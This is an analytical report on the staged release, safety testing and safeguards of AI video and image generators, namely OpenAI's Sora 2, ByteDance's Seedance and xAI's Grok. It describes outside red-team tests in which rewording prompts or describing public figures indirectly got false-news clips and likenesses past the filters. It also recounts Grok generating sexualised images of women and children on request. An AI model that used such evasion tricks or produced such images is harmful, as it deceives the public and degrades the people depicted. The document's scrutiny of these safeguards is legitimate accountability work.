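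The Sora 2 card improved on its predecessor in one respect, its reporting of filter results. OpenAI added results for violence and self-harm, and for every category it published both how many harmless videos the filters allowed and how many violations they caught.

OpenAI disclosed much less about how it had gathered the evidence. In 2024 it had counted the generations its red teamers tested and named the outside testers. For Sora 2 it gave no count of testers or generations and no dates for the red teaming, and it thanked only its own teams. It mentioned "internal red teamers" in the overview but described work by external testers from its Red Team Network in a later section. Both groups may have taken part, but readers cannot tell how much of the testing the external testers did.

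OpenAI also left out the sample sizes, which it had given in 2024, and mentioned only "thousands" of prompts in total. If the result for violence came from 250 violating videos, the true recall could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. With 2,000 videos, the range would narrow to about 94% to 96%. Without the sample sizes, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filters were really weaker against violence than against political persuasion, where recall was 95.52%.

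The Sora 2 card also contains no findings from the first Sora's pilot with uploaded pictures of people. That pilot could have provided the most relevant evidence on likeness for an app built around cameos.

### What OpenAI did not measure

Red teamers examined youth safety and the use of people's likenesses, but OpenAI published no separate results for minors, bullying or fraud. It also didn't report how often its filters blocked attempts to generate videos of real people who had never recorded a cameo, although its promises about consent depended on those filters.

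The card does not mention copyright. In 2024 OpenAI banned content that violated intellectual property rights, and its software rewrote prompts to describe branded objects in generic terms. With Sora 2, it let users generate copyrighted characters and told reporters that it would block them when rights holders asked, according to NPR's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025). OpenAI's filter test measured violations of its own rules, so it could not measure the risks of a permissive rule, even with perfect scores.

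The consent rule had a similar gap for dead public figures. OpenAI told PCMag that it did "allow the generation of historical figures", according to Futurism's *Sponge Who Knocks*, although a strict reading of the rule would have excluded the dead because they cannot record cameos. NPR easily made a fake Richard Nixon announce that the moon landing was a hoax. OpenAI did not mention the exception for historical figures in the card or report any test of degrading or deceptive videos of the dead.

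OpenAI described its watermark and metadata but reported no test of how easily users could remove them. This was a serious omission, because OpenAI relied on these marks for deceptive videos that its classifiers could not recognise. It could have tried common removal methods on a few hundred clips and published how many marks survived. It also said its internal tools could trace videos back to Sora with "high accuracy", but gave no error rate.

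OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to the public feed than to other videos, but did not publish how well they worked, which it could have measured before launch. It could have learned little in advance about addiction or the spread of false clips, because these depend on large numbers of strangers using the app together. OpenAI planned to poll users about their wellbeing, and Altman made continuing the service conditional on most users feeling, looking back over six months, that Sora had made their lives better. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would discontinue the service. The company had set no comparable condition for DALL·E 2. But a survey of Sora's users would miss people who appeared in videos without joining, and viewers on other platforms who mistook a clip for news.

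## The Sora app from invitations to closure

OpenAI opened the Sora app to invited iPhone users in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025, let people in several countries join without an invitation a month later, and shut it down on 26 April 2026. While the app was open, film studios, the families of dead celebrities and an actors' union objected to what users were making, and OpenAI changed some of its rules. Outside testers also generated videos that the launch safeguards were supposed to block. Yet the reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora concerned computing power and strategy rather than safety.

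### How access widened

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | iPhone app opens by invitation in the US and Canada |
| 6 October 2025 | Other companies can build Sora 2 into their software through an API |
| Late October 2025 | Sign-up without a code in the US, Canada, Japan and South Korea; app launches in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam |
| 4 November 2025 | Android app launches |
| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI announces the closure |
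| 26 April 2026 | App and website close |
| 24 September 2026 | API closes |

Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced that the app had passed a million downloads in less than five days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's TikTok of AI slop hit one million downloads faster than ChatGPT*. iThinkDifferent's *Sora hits one million downloads faster than ChatGPT* reported that the analytics firm Appfigures had recorded only 627,000 iPhone downloads in the first week. OpenAI was in a better position to know. Neither figure counts users, however, because anyone in the two countries could download the app but needed a code to use it, as BGR's *Sora Reaches 1M Downloads On iPhone Faster Than ChatGPT* pointed out. Peebles also promised "fixes to overmoderation", which suggests that many early users had complained about refusals of harmless requests.

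OpenAI opened Sora 2 to other companies' software before it opened the app to everyone. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates the API to 6 October, six days after the app's launch and about three weeks before people could join without a code. OpenAI had taken these steps in the opposite order with DALL·E 2. In early October, anyone in any country could already use Sora 2 without waiting through the video service Invideo, according to BetaNews' *Text-to-video app Sora surges past 1 million downloads*. People without an invitation could therefore soon use the video generator, though not the social app.

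OpenAI dropped the invitation code requirement in four countries only "for a limited time", according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). When the Android version arrived days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) reported that new users would need a code at first. In the spring of 2026, *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* still described free use of the app as invitation-only. By then, OpenAI had added more countries, including Argentina, according to La Nación's *Sora, la aplicación de ChatGPT que permite generar videos*. The app may never have been open to everyone in all its markets, although people in the largest ones could join without an invitation for at least some of the time.

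OpenAI had accepted no video uploads at launch, but in the same week that it dropped the invite codes, it began letting users upload a clip and turn its subject into a reusable character, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025). OpenAI gave harmless examples such as a cat, a plush toy and a doodle, eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reported. But it was accepting a riskier kind of upload at the same time as it opened the app to people without invitations. With the first Sora, it had tested uploads of people with a small pilot group.

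### How far an invitation limited exposure

The invitations were easy to buy. 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay* reported about 20 active listings for codes and 30 completed sales. The reporter paid $12, received a working code within minutes and got four new codes on activating the account. A seller could use one of the four to open another account, sell the other three and repeat this without limit. OpenAI's terms forbade resale, as ETCentric's *OpenAI Sora 2 Vid Generator Has Sound and Social Features* noted, but Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* described the market as thriving.

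Anyone could therefore buy an invitation for a small fee, so requiring one did not check who users were. It may still have put off some casual abusers, and it let OpenAI slow growth when its servers were full. The scarcity also made the app more attractive. *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale* (Barrington and Farid, 2026) attributes part of the early demand to the "clever invitation-only roll out", which would mean that the invitations drew in some of the people they were supposed to hold back.

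The larger weakness was that OpenAI had limited who could make videos but not who could see them. Users could download a clip and post it anywhere. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, identified three Sora videos that went viral while the app was still invite-only (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025, *OpenAI's Sora: When Seeing Should Not Be Believing*). People shared them as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters in early October. The clips drew millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers apparently believed them despite the visible Sora watermark.

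Capping the number of users reduces the number of harmful clips, probably roughly in proportion, but does little to limit how many people see each one. Three Sora clips reached more people than had downloaded the app. OpenAI could have limited the audience by preventing users from downloading clips during the invitation stage. Some users would have recorded their screens instead, and the app would have spread more slowly, but OpenAI would have had more time to see what people were making before it circulated outside the app.

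### Disputes over characters, faces and watermarks

The dispute over copyright began before the launch, when OpenAI told studios and talent agencies that Sora might reproduce their material unless they opted out, as Newsio (2025) noted, citing the Wall Street Journal. Soon after the launch, users were sharing clips of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking methamphetamine. By 6 October the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, had objected that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Public Citizen's *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter from an American consumer-advocacy group, cites both the clips and the objection.

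By early November, OpenAI had given way and switched to an opt-in policy for rights holders, according to ARY News' *OpenAI’s Sora App now widely available for Android users in seven countries*. In December it announced an agreement with Disney, which had spent much of the year sending AI companies cease-and-desist letters, according to Tech Between the Lines' *OpenAI Killed Sora in Six Months* (2026). Disney would license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It would also show selected fan videos on Disney+, according to VentureBeat (2026). The studios regained control over their characters, and OpenAI gained a partner it could hardly have attracted under the old policy.

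Families also had to object to the use of their dead relatives' likenesses. OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures, and users made them of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin and the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. In October OpenAI stopped Sora from generating King, and ARY News reported in November that the block was still in place. OpenAI also cracked down on outlandish videos of the singer Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to AP (2026).

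This remedy was weaker than the one the studios got. Someone had to notice the videos and complain forcefully enough to make OpenAI act, which is easier for King's estate than for the family of a minor politician who died in 1970. OpenAI's March 2026 safety post mentioned measures to block depictions of public figures who had not made a cameo, but did not say whether these covered the dead.

OpenAI's rules already prohibited videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not consented to appear in Sora, but users made them anyway. OpenAI tightened its safeguards around 20 October under pressure from Cranston and SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The videos showed that the filters protecting people without a cameo could fail, but OpenAI published no failure rate from before or after the change, so outsiders could not tell how much better the new safeguards were.

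Sora refused to make a video of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky when NewsGuard's testers named him, but on 10 October their request for "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a man in military-style clothes who resembled him. The same request failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October, as did similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. OpenAI may have fixed the gap within five days, though Sora may just have responded differently to the same request.

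OpenAI also gave people more control over videos that used their cameos. (Cameo, a company that sells personal videos from celebrities, sued over the name, and OpenAI then renamed the feature "characters.") By March 2026, users could turn on a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations, according to OpenAI. That would probably have blocked some of the fetish videos that strangers had made with Katie Notopoulos's cameo. But the setting was off by default, so it did not help users who hadn't foreseen the problem.

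The complaint about watermarks produced the least change. By 7 October, tools for removing Sora's watermark had flooded the web, according to a 404 Media headline that Public Citizen cited. NewsGuard tried a free one, which took about four minutes and left a slight blur where the mark had been. When NewsGuard asked how easy removal was, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix described the moving watermark, C2PA metadata and internal search tools but did not answer the question. At launch OpenAI had promised visible watermarks on all outputs, but in March it wrote that "many outputs" carried them. It did promise a visible watermark on every shared video made from uploaded photos of people.

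### What outside testers found

Rubinson and Chomnalez describe how NewsGuard tested whether Sora would make videos of false news. On 14 October, two analysts took the 20 most recent false claims in the company's database, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora refused to depict them. They typed each claim into the app as a plain statement. If Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings, such as "immigration official" instead of "ICE agent". Sora made convincing videos for 16 of the 20 claims, including all five that came from Russian influence operations. Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading the false claim.

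Sora produced 11 of the 16 videos on the first attempt. It initially refused nine other claims, but rewording got five of them past the filter. Shen and colleagues found that Sora's users were already sharing similar tricks.

NewsGuard tested only 20 claims, so the true rate for claims like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Its 80% figure also does not imply that Sora's filters had a recall of 20%, because OpenAI measured recall against its own rules for what a video may contain, and a fictional news report does not necessarily break them. Felix told NewsGuard that OpenAI prohibits "misleading others through impersonation, scams, or fraud" and acts when it detects misuse. That rule mainly concerns what people do with a video, which a filter cannot detect from the clip.

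This explains how Sora could score 95.52% on forbidden political persuasion in OpenAI's test and still make most of the videos NewsGuard asked for. One showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl. The claim was false and could have hurt the company, but it wasn't political persuasion. OpenAI had not published a test of fake news reports, though it could easily have run one with a public list of false claims.

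Ekō, a corporate accountability group, tested the protections for teenagers. *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) describes how researchers created teen accounts and used simple prompts to make 22 harmful videos. One showed a young girl snorting the painkiller Percocet, others suggested self-harm, and some were role-plays of school shootings. Some videos portrayed Black boys as armed or aggressive although the prompts had not mentioned race. Within minutes of sign-up, the accounts' feeds also recommended antisemitic caricatures, racist memes and violent animations.

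The 22 videos show that the filters could fail for teenagers, but not how often, because that also depends on how many attempts the researchers made. Still, the self-harm videos are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported recall of 99.70% in that category. Ekō's researchers may have written prompts unlike those in OpenAI's test, or they may have counted as harmful some videos that OpenAI's graders would have allowed. Either explanation would mean that a high score on OpenAI's test did not guarantee the protection a parent might expect.

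The recommendations are probably the more important finding, because the feed showed harmful videos to new accounts, whereas a teenager has to ask for a harmful video to generate one. OpenAI wrote in its March 2026 post that it had designed the feed to suit all users and filtered out harmful or age-inappropriate content for teenagers. It gave no measurements, either then or at launch.

Other outsiders reached similar conclusions less systematically. Misinformation researchers told the Guardian they could generate videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, according to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025). A civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips and blamed their spread partly on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". If the group is right, even a filter that enforced the rules perfectly would have let the clips through.

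NewsGuard later used 20 Sora videos of false claims to test whether chatbots could recognise AI footage. The Decoder reported that xAI's Grok failed 95% of the time and Google's Gemini 78%. ChatGPT failed 92.5% of the time, even though OpenAI also makes Sora.

### Public Citizen's demand for withdrawal

In a letter to Sam Altman dated 10 November, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2 from the app, the website and the API. Branch accused the company of a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushing products to market that were unsafe or lacked necessary guardrails. He relied on others' evidence, including NewsGuard's test, the Cranston videos, the fetish clips and a report that researchers had bypassed Sora's checks against impersonation within 24 hours. Branch wanted OpenAI to suspend public access indefinitely, work with legal experts and civil rights groups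 on firm limits, and adopt a process that provided "guarantees" against profound social risks before any release.

According to Fortune (2025), the letter said OpenAI had rushed because it wanted to launch before its competitors. The timing fits that explanation. The Decoder reported at the launch that Meta was working on a similar feed of AI videos, and most of OpenAI's staff got the app only a week before the public did. But these facts do not prove the motive. As with DALL·E 2, only internal records could show whether OpenAI launched earlier than its safety staff wanted.

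OpenAI kept Sora available and went on adding countries and features. It justified this with its usual argument for iterative deployment, that a company has to release a tool in order to make it safe. OpenAI had promised in the system card, for the same reason, to keep learning from how people used Sora 2.

Some of what happened supports that argument. A red team probably would not have thought of pregnancy videos as a form of harassment, and OpenAI added a setting to address the problem after users complained. The description that produced a man resembling Zelensky is another example, because people can refer to a politician in many ways and a large public will find more of them than a few testers. OpenAI also tightened its protection of actors before it let anyone join without a code, which is how staged release is supposed to work.

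But OpenAI knew about, or could have found, most of the problems in Branch's letter without a public release. It knew that Sora would generate copyrighted characters, because it had warned the studios, and that users could generate dead celebrities, because it had chosen to allow this. It could have tested watermark removal in an afternoon, and it could have set up teen accounts, as Ekō did, before it let teenagers in. In these cases, OpenAI learned from the release how loudly people would object. The people harmed, such as King's family, had no part in the decision.

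Branch also went too far in places. The letter calls the safeguards "non-existent in practice", but Sora refused nine of NewsGuard's 20 claims at first and blocked the attempts to depict Trump and Musk. No test before release can guarantee that a video generator will cause no serious social harm, so Branch's condition would amount to a permanent ban on Sora and probably on its competitors. OpenAI would have found it harder to answer a narrower demand that it fix the faults it already knew about and publish test results for likeness and for teenagers before admitting more people.

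### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Sora's popularity faded within months. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that new downloads fell by 32% from November to December, a time of year when most apps do well. By January the app had dropped out of the top 100 in Apple's US App Store, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal later reported that Sora's daily users peaked at about a million soon after launch and then fell to less than half of that. Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to one unnamed person cited in a sentence from the article that Kotaku quoted.

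The estimate is plausible. A cost of $1 million a day spread over 500,000 daily users is $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Free users could make about five ten-second videos a day, which would have cost $5 at the 10 cents a second that OpenAI charged developers for the standard model. OpenAI's own costs may have been lower than its prices, but few apps can afford to give free users that much.

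Even so, OpenAI kept improving Sora. On 12 March 2026 it added longer videos and higher resolution to the API, and on 19 March it added an editor to the app, according to TechInformed (2026). It published its safety post, *Creating with Sora safely*, on 23 March and announced the next day that it was closing Sora.

OpenAI publicly attributed the closure to a need to focus and growing demand for computing power, and said the Sora team would work on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Altman told staff that the company would wind down every product that used its video models, including ChatGPT's video functions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026).

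Journalists' accounts mostly agree with this explanation. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) pointed to a shortage of processing power at all the leading AI companies. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Heath, 2026) also named graphics chips as the cause. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, OpenAI had already moved Sora's computing resources to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed training another video model, but the company considered it too expensive. By then, Sora 2 Pro had fallen to 19th place in a public ranking of video generators. VentureBeat linked the change of strategy to the rise of Anthropic, whose Claude models were winning over businesses and software developers.

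The closure also ended the agreement with Disney, which cancelled its planned investment. Heath describes the deal as a handshake, so it may never have become a binding contract. Disney learned of the decision about an hour before the public did, according to Tech Between the Lines. Disney said in a statement that it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would keep working with other AI platforms.

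Neither OpenAI's statements nor these reports give safety as a cause. The way OpenAI closed the API also suggests that safety was not an urgent concern. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. It gave Sora's API customers exactly six months. OpenAI is also unlikely to have decided the model was too dangerous, because it kept selling access until September and invited users to upload photos of their relatives the day before it announced the closure. The app closed sooner, after 33 days, possibly because it had the free users.

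The disputes may still have contributed indirectly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* cites a Wall Street Journal report of copyright problems and a growing worry inside OpenAI that low-quality clips would damage its brand. Those worries overlap with the critics' complaints, but a company can worry about its reputation without concluding that a product is unsafe. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI, was angry that change seemed to come only for business reasons and not because of harm.

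At launch, Altman promised to change or close Sora if most users did not feel better off after six months. OpenAI announced the closure six days before that period ended on 30 March, and did not mention the promise or any survey of users in its statement.

According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, users could export their videos, and OpenAI would then permanently delete the data connected with their use of Sora. OpenAI could not delete copies that people had posted elsewhere. It did not explain in the notice whether its internal tools for tracing such copies to Sora would still work after the deletion.

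## Seedance 2.0: launch in China, pause and release country by country

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026. Within days, the major studios threatened legal action over users' clips of Hollywood stars and characters. ByteDance paused the worldwide launch and added safeguards. It began releasing the system outside China, a few countries at a time, in the week that OpenAI announced the closure of Sora, and reached the United States on 7 April.

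ByteDance controlled access to Seedance mainly by country rather than by invitation, which had been OpenAI's main method for early access to Sora. Releasing by country can let a developer avoid the places where it is most likely to be sued. It can also make a release safer if the developer finds and fixes problems in the first countries before releasing in others.

### The launch in China and the complaints

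ByteDance first offered Seedance 2.0 to users of Jianying, its video editor for the Chinese market. TechSpot reported that it planned to bring the model to CapCut, its editor for other countries, soon afterwards. The model could make 15-second clips with sound. On 11 February the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted one on X showing AI versions of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, and wrote that it had taken "a 2 line prompt". The clip drew 1.7 million views, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*. Rhett Reese, a screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, responded that it was "likely over" for people like him.

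Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, accused ByteDance of launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*). On 13 February Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, accusing it of training Seedance on Disney's works. Netflix called the model a "high-speed piracy engine" (Piracy Monitor, 2026, *ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 AI video generator is a ‘high-speed piracy engine’*). Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance and Sony Pictures also sent letters. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its own, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios (2026, *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0*). Its examples included SpongeBob SquarePants and a copy of a scene from *Stranger Things* (Sunil, 2026, *Hollywood strikes copyright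 deal with ByteDance over AI tools*).

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union that had pressed OpenAI over the Bryan Cranston videos, condemned Seedance on 13 February. The same day, Japanese minister Kimi Onoda announced plans to investigate, and on 26 February confirmed that the authorities had asked ByteDance to make changes. These dates come from an AI-generated timeline accompanying Caixin's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). The inquiry concerned possible violations of rights and inappropriate content, according to OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026). Users had also made videos of the Japanese anime heroes Luffy and Goku fighting each other.

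ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property. It told the BBC that it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards", according to Engadget's *ByteDance has reportedly suspended the global rollout*. On 15 February Li Liang, a vice president at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced that Seedance would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. The European Commission's IP Helpdesk reported in *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) that ByteDance still had not explained exactly what it would change for the studios, and that the association wanted measures it could verify.

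*ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that the studios wanted ByteDance to stop training its models on their works and to stop users from generating their characters. None of the safeguards ByteDance added later addressed the complaint about training. Filtering SpongeBob out of finished videos does not change what the model was trained on, and ByteDance has not disclosed Seedance's training data.

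### The pause and the wider release

In March The Information reported, citing two anonymous sources, that ByteDance had suspended the global launch. Caixin confirmed this on 16 March through its own sources close to the company and linked the decision to the copyright disputes. As Engadget wrote, the planned launch date was unclear. Software developers had expected API access on 24 February, while a mid-March date circulated for the worldwide launch. Both dates may be right, because companies often release an app and an API separately. If the February date is right, the delay began about three weeks before Caixin confirmed the pause.

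CapCut was offering Seedance in seven countries nine days after Caixin's confirmation. The company recorded each later step in *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026). The table also includes Seedance 2.5, the successor ByteDance launched in the summer.

| Date in 2026 | System | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| About 12 February | Seedance 2.0 | Users of ByteDance's apps in China |
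| By 25 March | Seedance 2.0 | Some paying CapCut users in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico |
| 25 and 28 March | Seedance 2.0 | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East, then some in Europe |
| 31 March | Seedance 2.0 | Japan |
| 7 April | Seedance 2.0 | The United States |
| 31 July | Seedance 2.5 | Users of Jimeng and Doubao Pro, two of ByteDance's Chinese apps |
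| Early August | Seedance 2.5 | CapCut subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America |
| 22 October | Seedance 2.5 in 4K | 20 film studios and directors |
| 16 November | Seedance 2.5 in 4K | Customers of the API |

ByteDance also sold Seedance 2.0 to businesses in more than 100 countries through its cloud division, BytePlus. The United States was not among them, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*, and it was unclear at the time whether Americans would ever get the model.

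American subscribers got Seedance 2.0 through CapCut, which warned that the model might take some time to reach everyone, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0*. It is less certain whether they can also use Seedance 2.5. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) leaves the United States off the list for the video model but offers the company's new image generator, Seedream 5.0 Pro, there. Sunil reported in August that both models were available in the American version of TikTok. He may have misread ByteDance's agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which covers models offered through TikTok's American joint venture, according to MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026). An agreement can cover a service before every model is available on it. CapCut is the better authority on its own app, so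 its American subscribers probably did not get Seedance 2.5 at launch.

### The new safeguards

ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams tested Seedance 2.0 with an outside red-teaming company before the CapCut release. CapCut then blocked users from making videos from pictures or footage containing real faces. Like OpenAI's limits on DALL·E 2 and Sora, this mainly protects private people.

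The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes the ban on faces as a direct response to the deepfake controversy. But if Robinson made the Cruise and Pitt clip from two lines of text alone, a ban on uploaded faces would not have stopped it. CapCut called the ban a restriction for the "initial rollout" and did not mention it among the safeguards for Seedance 2.5. That model accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips in a single request, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), so there is much more uploaded material to check.

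To keep out copyrighted characters, CapCut blocks prompts and source material that break its rules and checks each result before showing it to the user. It also monitors for violations, takes reports in the app and works with rights holders. CapCut has not explained how its software recognises a character. As with Sora, rewording prompts helped users get past the filters. The Next Web reported in March that testers could still use creative prompts to get "likeness-adjacent" characters, which evoked a real person or a protected character without copying them exactly. It gave no failure rate, so such results may have been rare.

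CapCut marks Seedance videos with a visible watermark, C2PA metadata and a new invisible watermark. The invisible watermark is meant to let ByteDance recognise a clip after someone edits it or posts it elsewhere. ByteDance can act on that information most easily on its own services, and it cannot delete a clip from X, where the Cruise and Pitt video spread. It has not published a test of how often the invisible watermark survives cropping, compression or screen recording.

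BytePlus gives approved business customers two ways around the ban on realistic faces. They can choose from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people, which lets an advertiser use the same presenter in ten videos without giving the model a picture of a real person. They can also use a real person who has given explicit permission. The protection depends on how BytePlus checks that permission, which The Decoder does not describe. A signed form, for example, would be easier to forge than the spoken consent that OpenAI requires for Custom Voices.

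### Seedance 2.5 and the agreement with Hollywood

Seedance 2.5 doubled the maximum clip length to 30 seconds. ByteDance again released it first in its Chinese apps, then opened the API on Volcano Engine, its Chinese cloud service, on 7 August (IT之家, *字节 Seedance 2.5 视频模型 API 上线，原生支持 30 秒视频直出*, 2026).

On 17 August the Motion Picture Association announced a memorandum of understanding with ByteDance, covering both Seedance and the image generator Seedream. Rivkin, who had found no meaningful safeguards in February, now praised work to put "meaningful guardrails" on both, according to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) reported that the association said ByteDance had acted on its feedback. The agreement came less than six months after the association's letter, although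 TheWrap had warned readers not to expect the February dispute to end as well as the one over Sora 2, in which OpenAI gave way to rights holders.

Neither side has described the agreed guardrails in detail, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*. The public statements concern safeguards and future cooperation, so the complaint about training data may be unresolved. Still, the studios' change of tone is decent evidence that the character filters improved, because their staff know the characters well and had good reason to keep complaining if Seedance still produced them. It is much weaker evidence that Seedance protects private individuals or teenagers.

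A separate test also favoured ByteDance. According to WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, Deadline reported in August that researchers had found Seedance 2.5 to be "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* described the result similarly and concluded that ByteDance seemed to have kept its promise.

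Neither summary gives the researchers' names, the number of prompts, the kinds of request that Seedance blocked or any that got through. If the researchers tried 20 prompts and Seedance blocked them all, the true failure rate for such prompts could be as high as about 14%. With 500 prompts and no failures, it would probably be below 1%. The result also depends on whether the researchers only named famous characters or also tried the indirect descriptions that had worked against Seedance 2.0 and Sora.

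In the autumn ByteDance released a 4K version of Seedance 2.5 in stages. It invited 20 leading studios and directors to use it on 22 October and opened the API 25 days later, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, which also reported positive feedback. About 20 works used the system during the trial, and one was due on satellite television as early as November, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K*. Professional film-makers can judge whether the picture is good enough for cinema, but, like the artists who tested the first Sora, they are unlikely to show how the public would abuse it. ByteDance had trained this version to render finer facial cues, which may make its fake people more convincing.

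### Safety or legal risk?

ByteDance published little that would let outsiders judge whether each step was safe. When it launched Seedance 2.0 on CapCut, it listed its safeguards and mentioned the outside red team, but it did not name the company or report its findings. The lessons it described from early beta testers all concerned creative uses, such as making cooking videos and product overviews. The limitations it acknowledged in the model included distorted audio and unstable detail, but not misuse. For the American launch, CapCut added one sentence to its March post. For Seedance 2.5 it mentioned "extensive stress-testing" and again gave no results. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 had many gaps but did report how often the filters failed in six categories.

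The order of countries fits concern about legal risk better than concern about safety. Dozens of other countries may have had Seedance on CapCut before Japan, where the government was investigating, and the United States, where the studios are based, got it a week after Japan. A deepfake can do as much harm in Indonesia as in California, so if safety had decided the order, ByteDance would have had reason to begin where it could moderate content best. It did not claim that it moderated best in the first seven countries. The Next Web noted that this first group left out the United States and India, which it called the company's two most complex regulatory markets.

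ByteDance opened Seedance in the United States more than four months before its agreement with the Motion Picture Association, while the dispute was still unresolved. It apparently thought the new filters made the legal risk acceptable, at least for paying CapCut users.

ByteDance also had too little time between countries to learn much. The American launch came at most about two weeks after the launch in the first seven countries. In that time ByteDance could notice that a filter was blocking too many harmless requests, or that users had found an obvious way around it, but it probably could not discover much harassment. CapCut said it would learn and improve as it expanded, but it did not report any change to the safeguards between one group of countries and the next.

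National limits on access did little to contain the videos. Seedance was officially available only in China when the Cruise and Pitt clip spread on X, and the first complaints came from California. OpenAI had the same problem when Sora was invitation-only.

The pause probably did more for safety than the order of countries. It gave ByteDance about six weeks between the Chinese launch and the first CapCut release to add protections, and the face ban also helped private people, who had not sent legal complaints. ByteDance could have added the same protections before it opened Seedance in China. OpenAI had already blocked uploaded photographs of realistic people when it launched Sora 2, and the disputes over copyrighted characters in that app had begun four months earlier. ByteDance therefore had good reason to expect the complaints it received in February.

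## Grok's image tools: wide release first, limits afterwards

ByteDance added safeguards before it offered Seedance outside China, but Elon Musk's xAI restricted Grok's image tools only after releasing them widely. In the last days of December 2025, xAI made it easy for users of X, the social network it owns, to have its chatbot Grok alter photos that other people had posted. Many users asked Grok to undress women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, a large share of them sexualised, before xAI limited the feature to paying users.

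### Grok Imagine and its "spicy" setting

xAI launched Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos, in early August 2025. At first only subscribers to SuperGrok, which cost $300 a year, or to X's Premium+ plan could use it, according to Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'*. They could switch on a "spicy" setting that produced sexualised content and partial nudity, which OpenAI and Google tried to keep out of their generators. By the end of December, less than five months later, people who paid nothing could also make and edit images through Grok on X.

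PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025) reports that the tool generally let users depict real people, including celebrities, with some extra restrictions. For example, it would not depict a pregnant Donald Trump. Users found it difficult but possible to make videos with nudity, and it was unclear which safeguards xAI had put in place. According to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, the company disclosed nothing about how it had built a later version, Grok Imagine 1.0.

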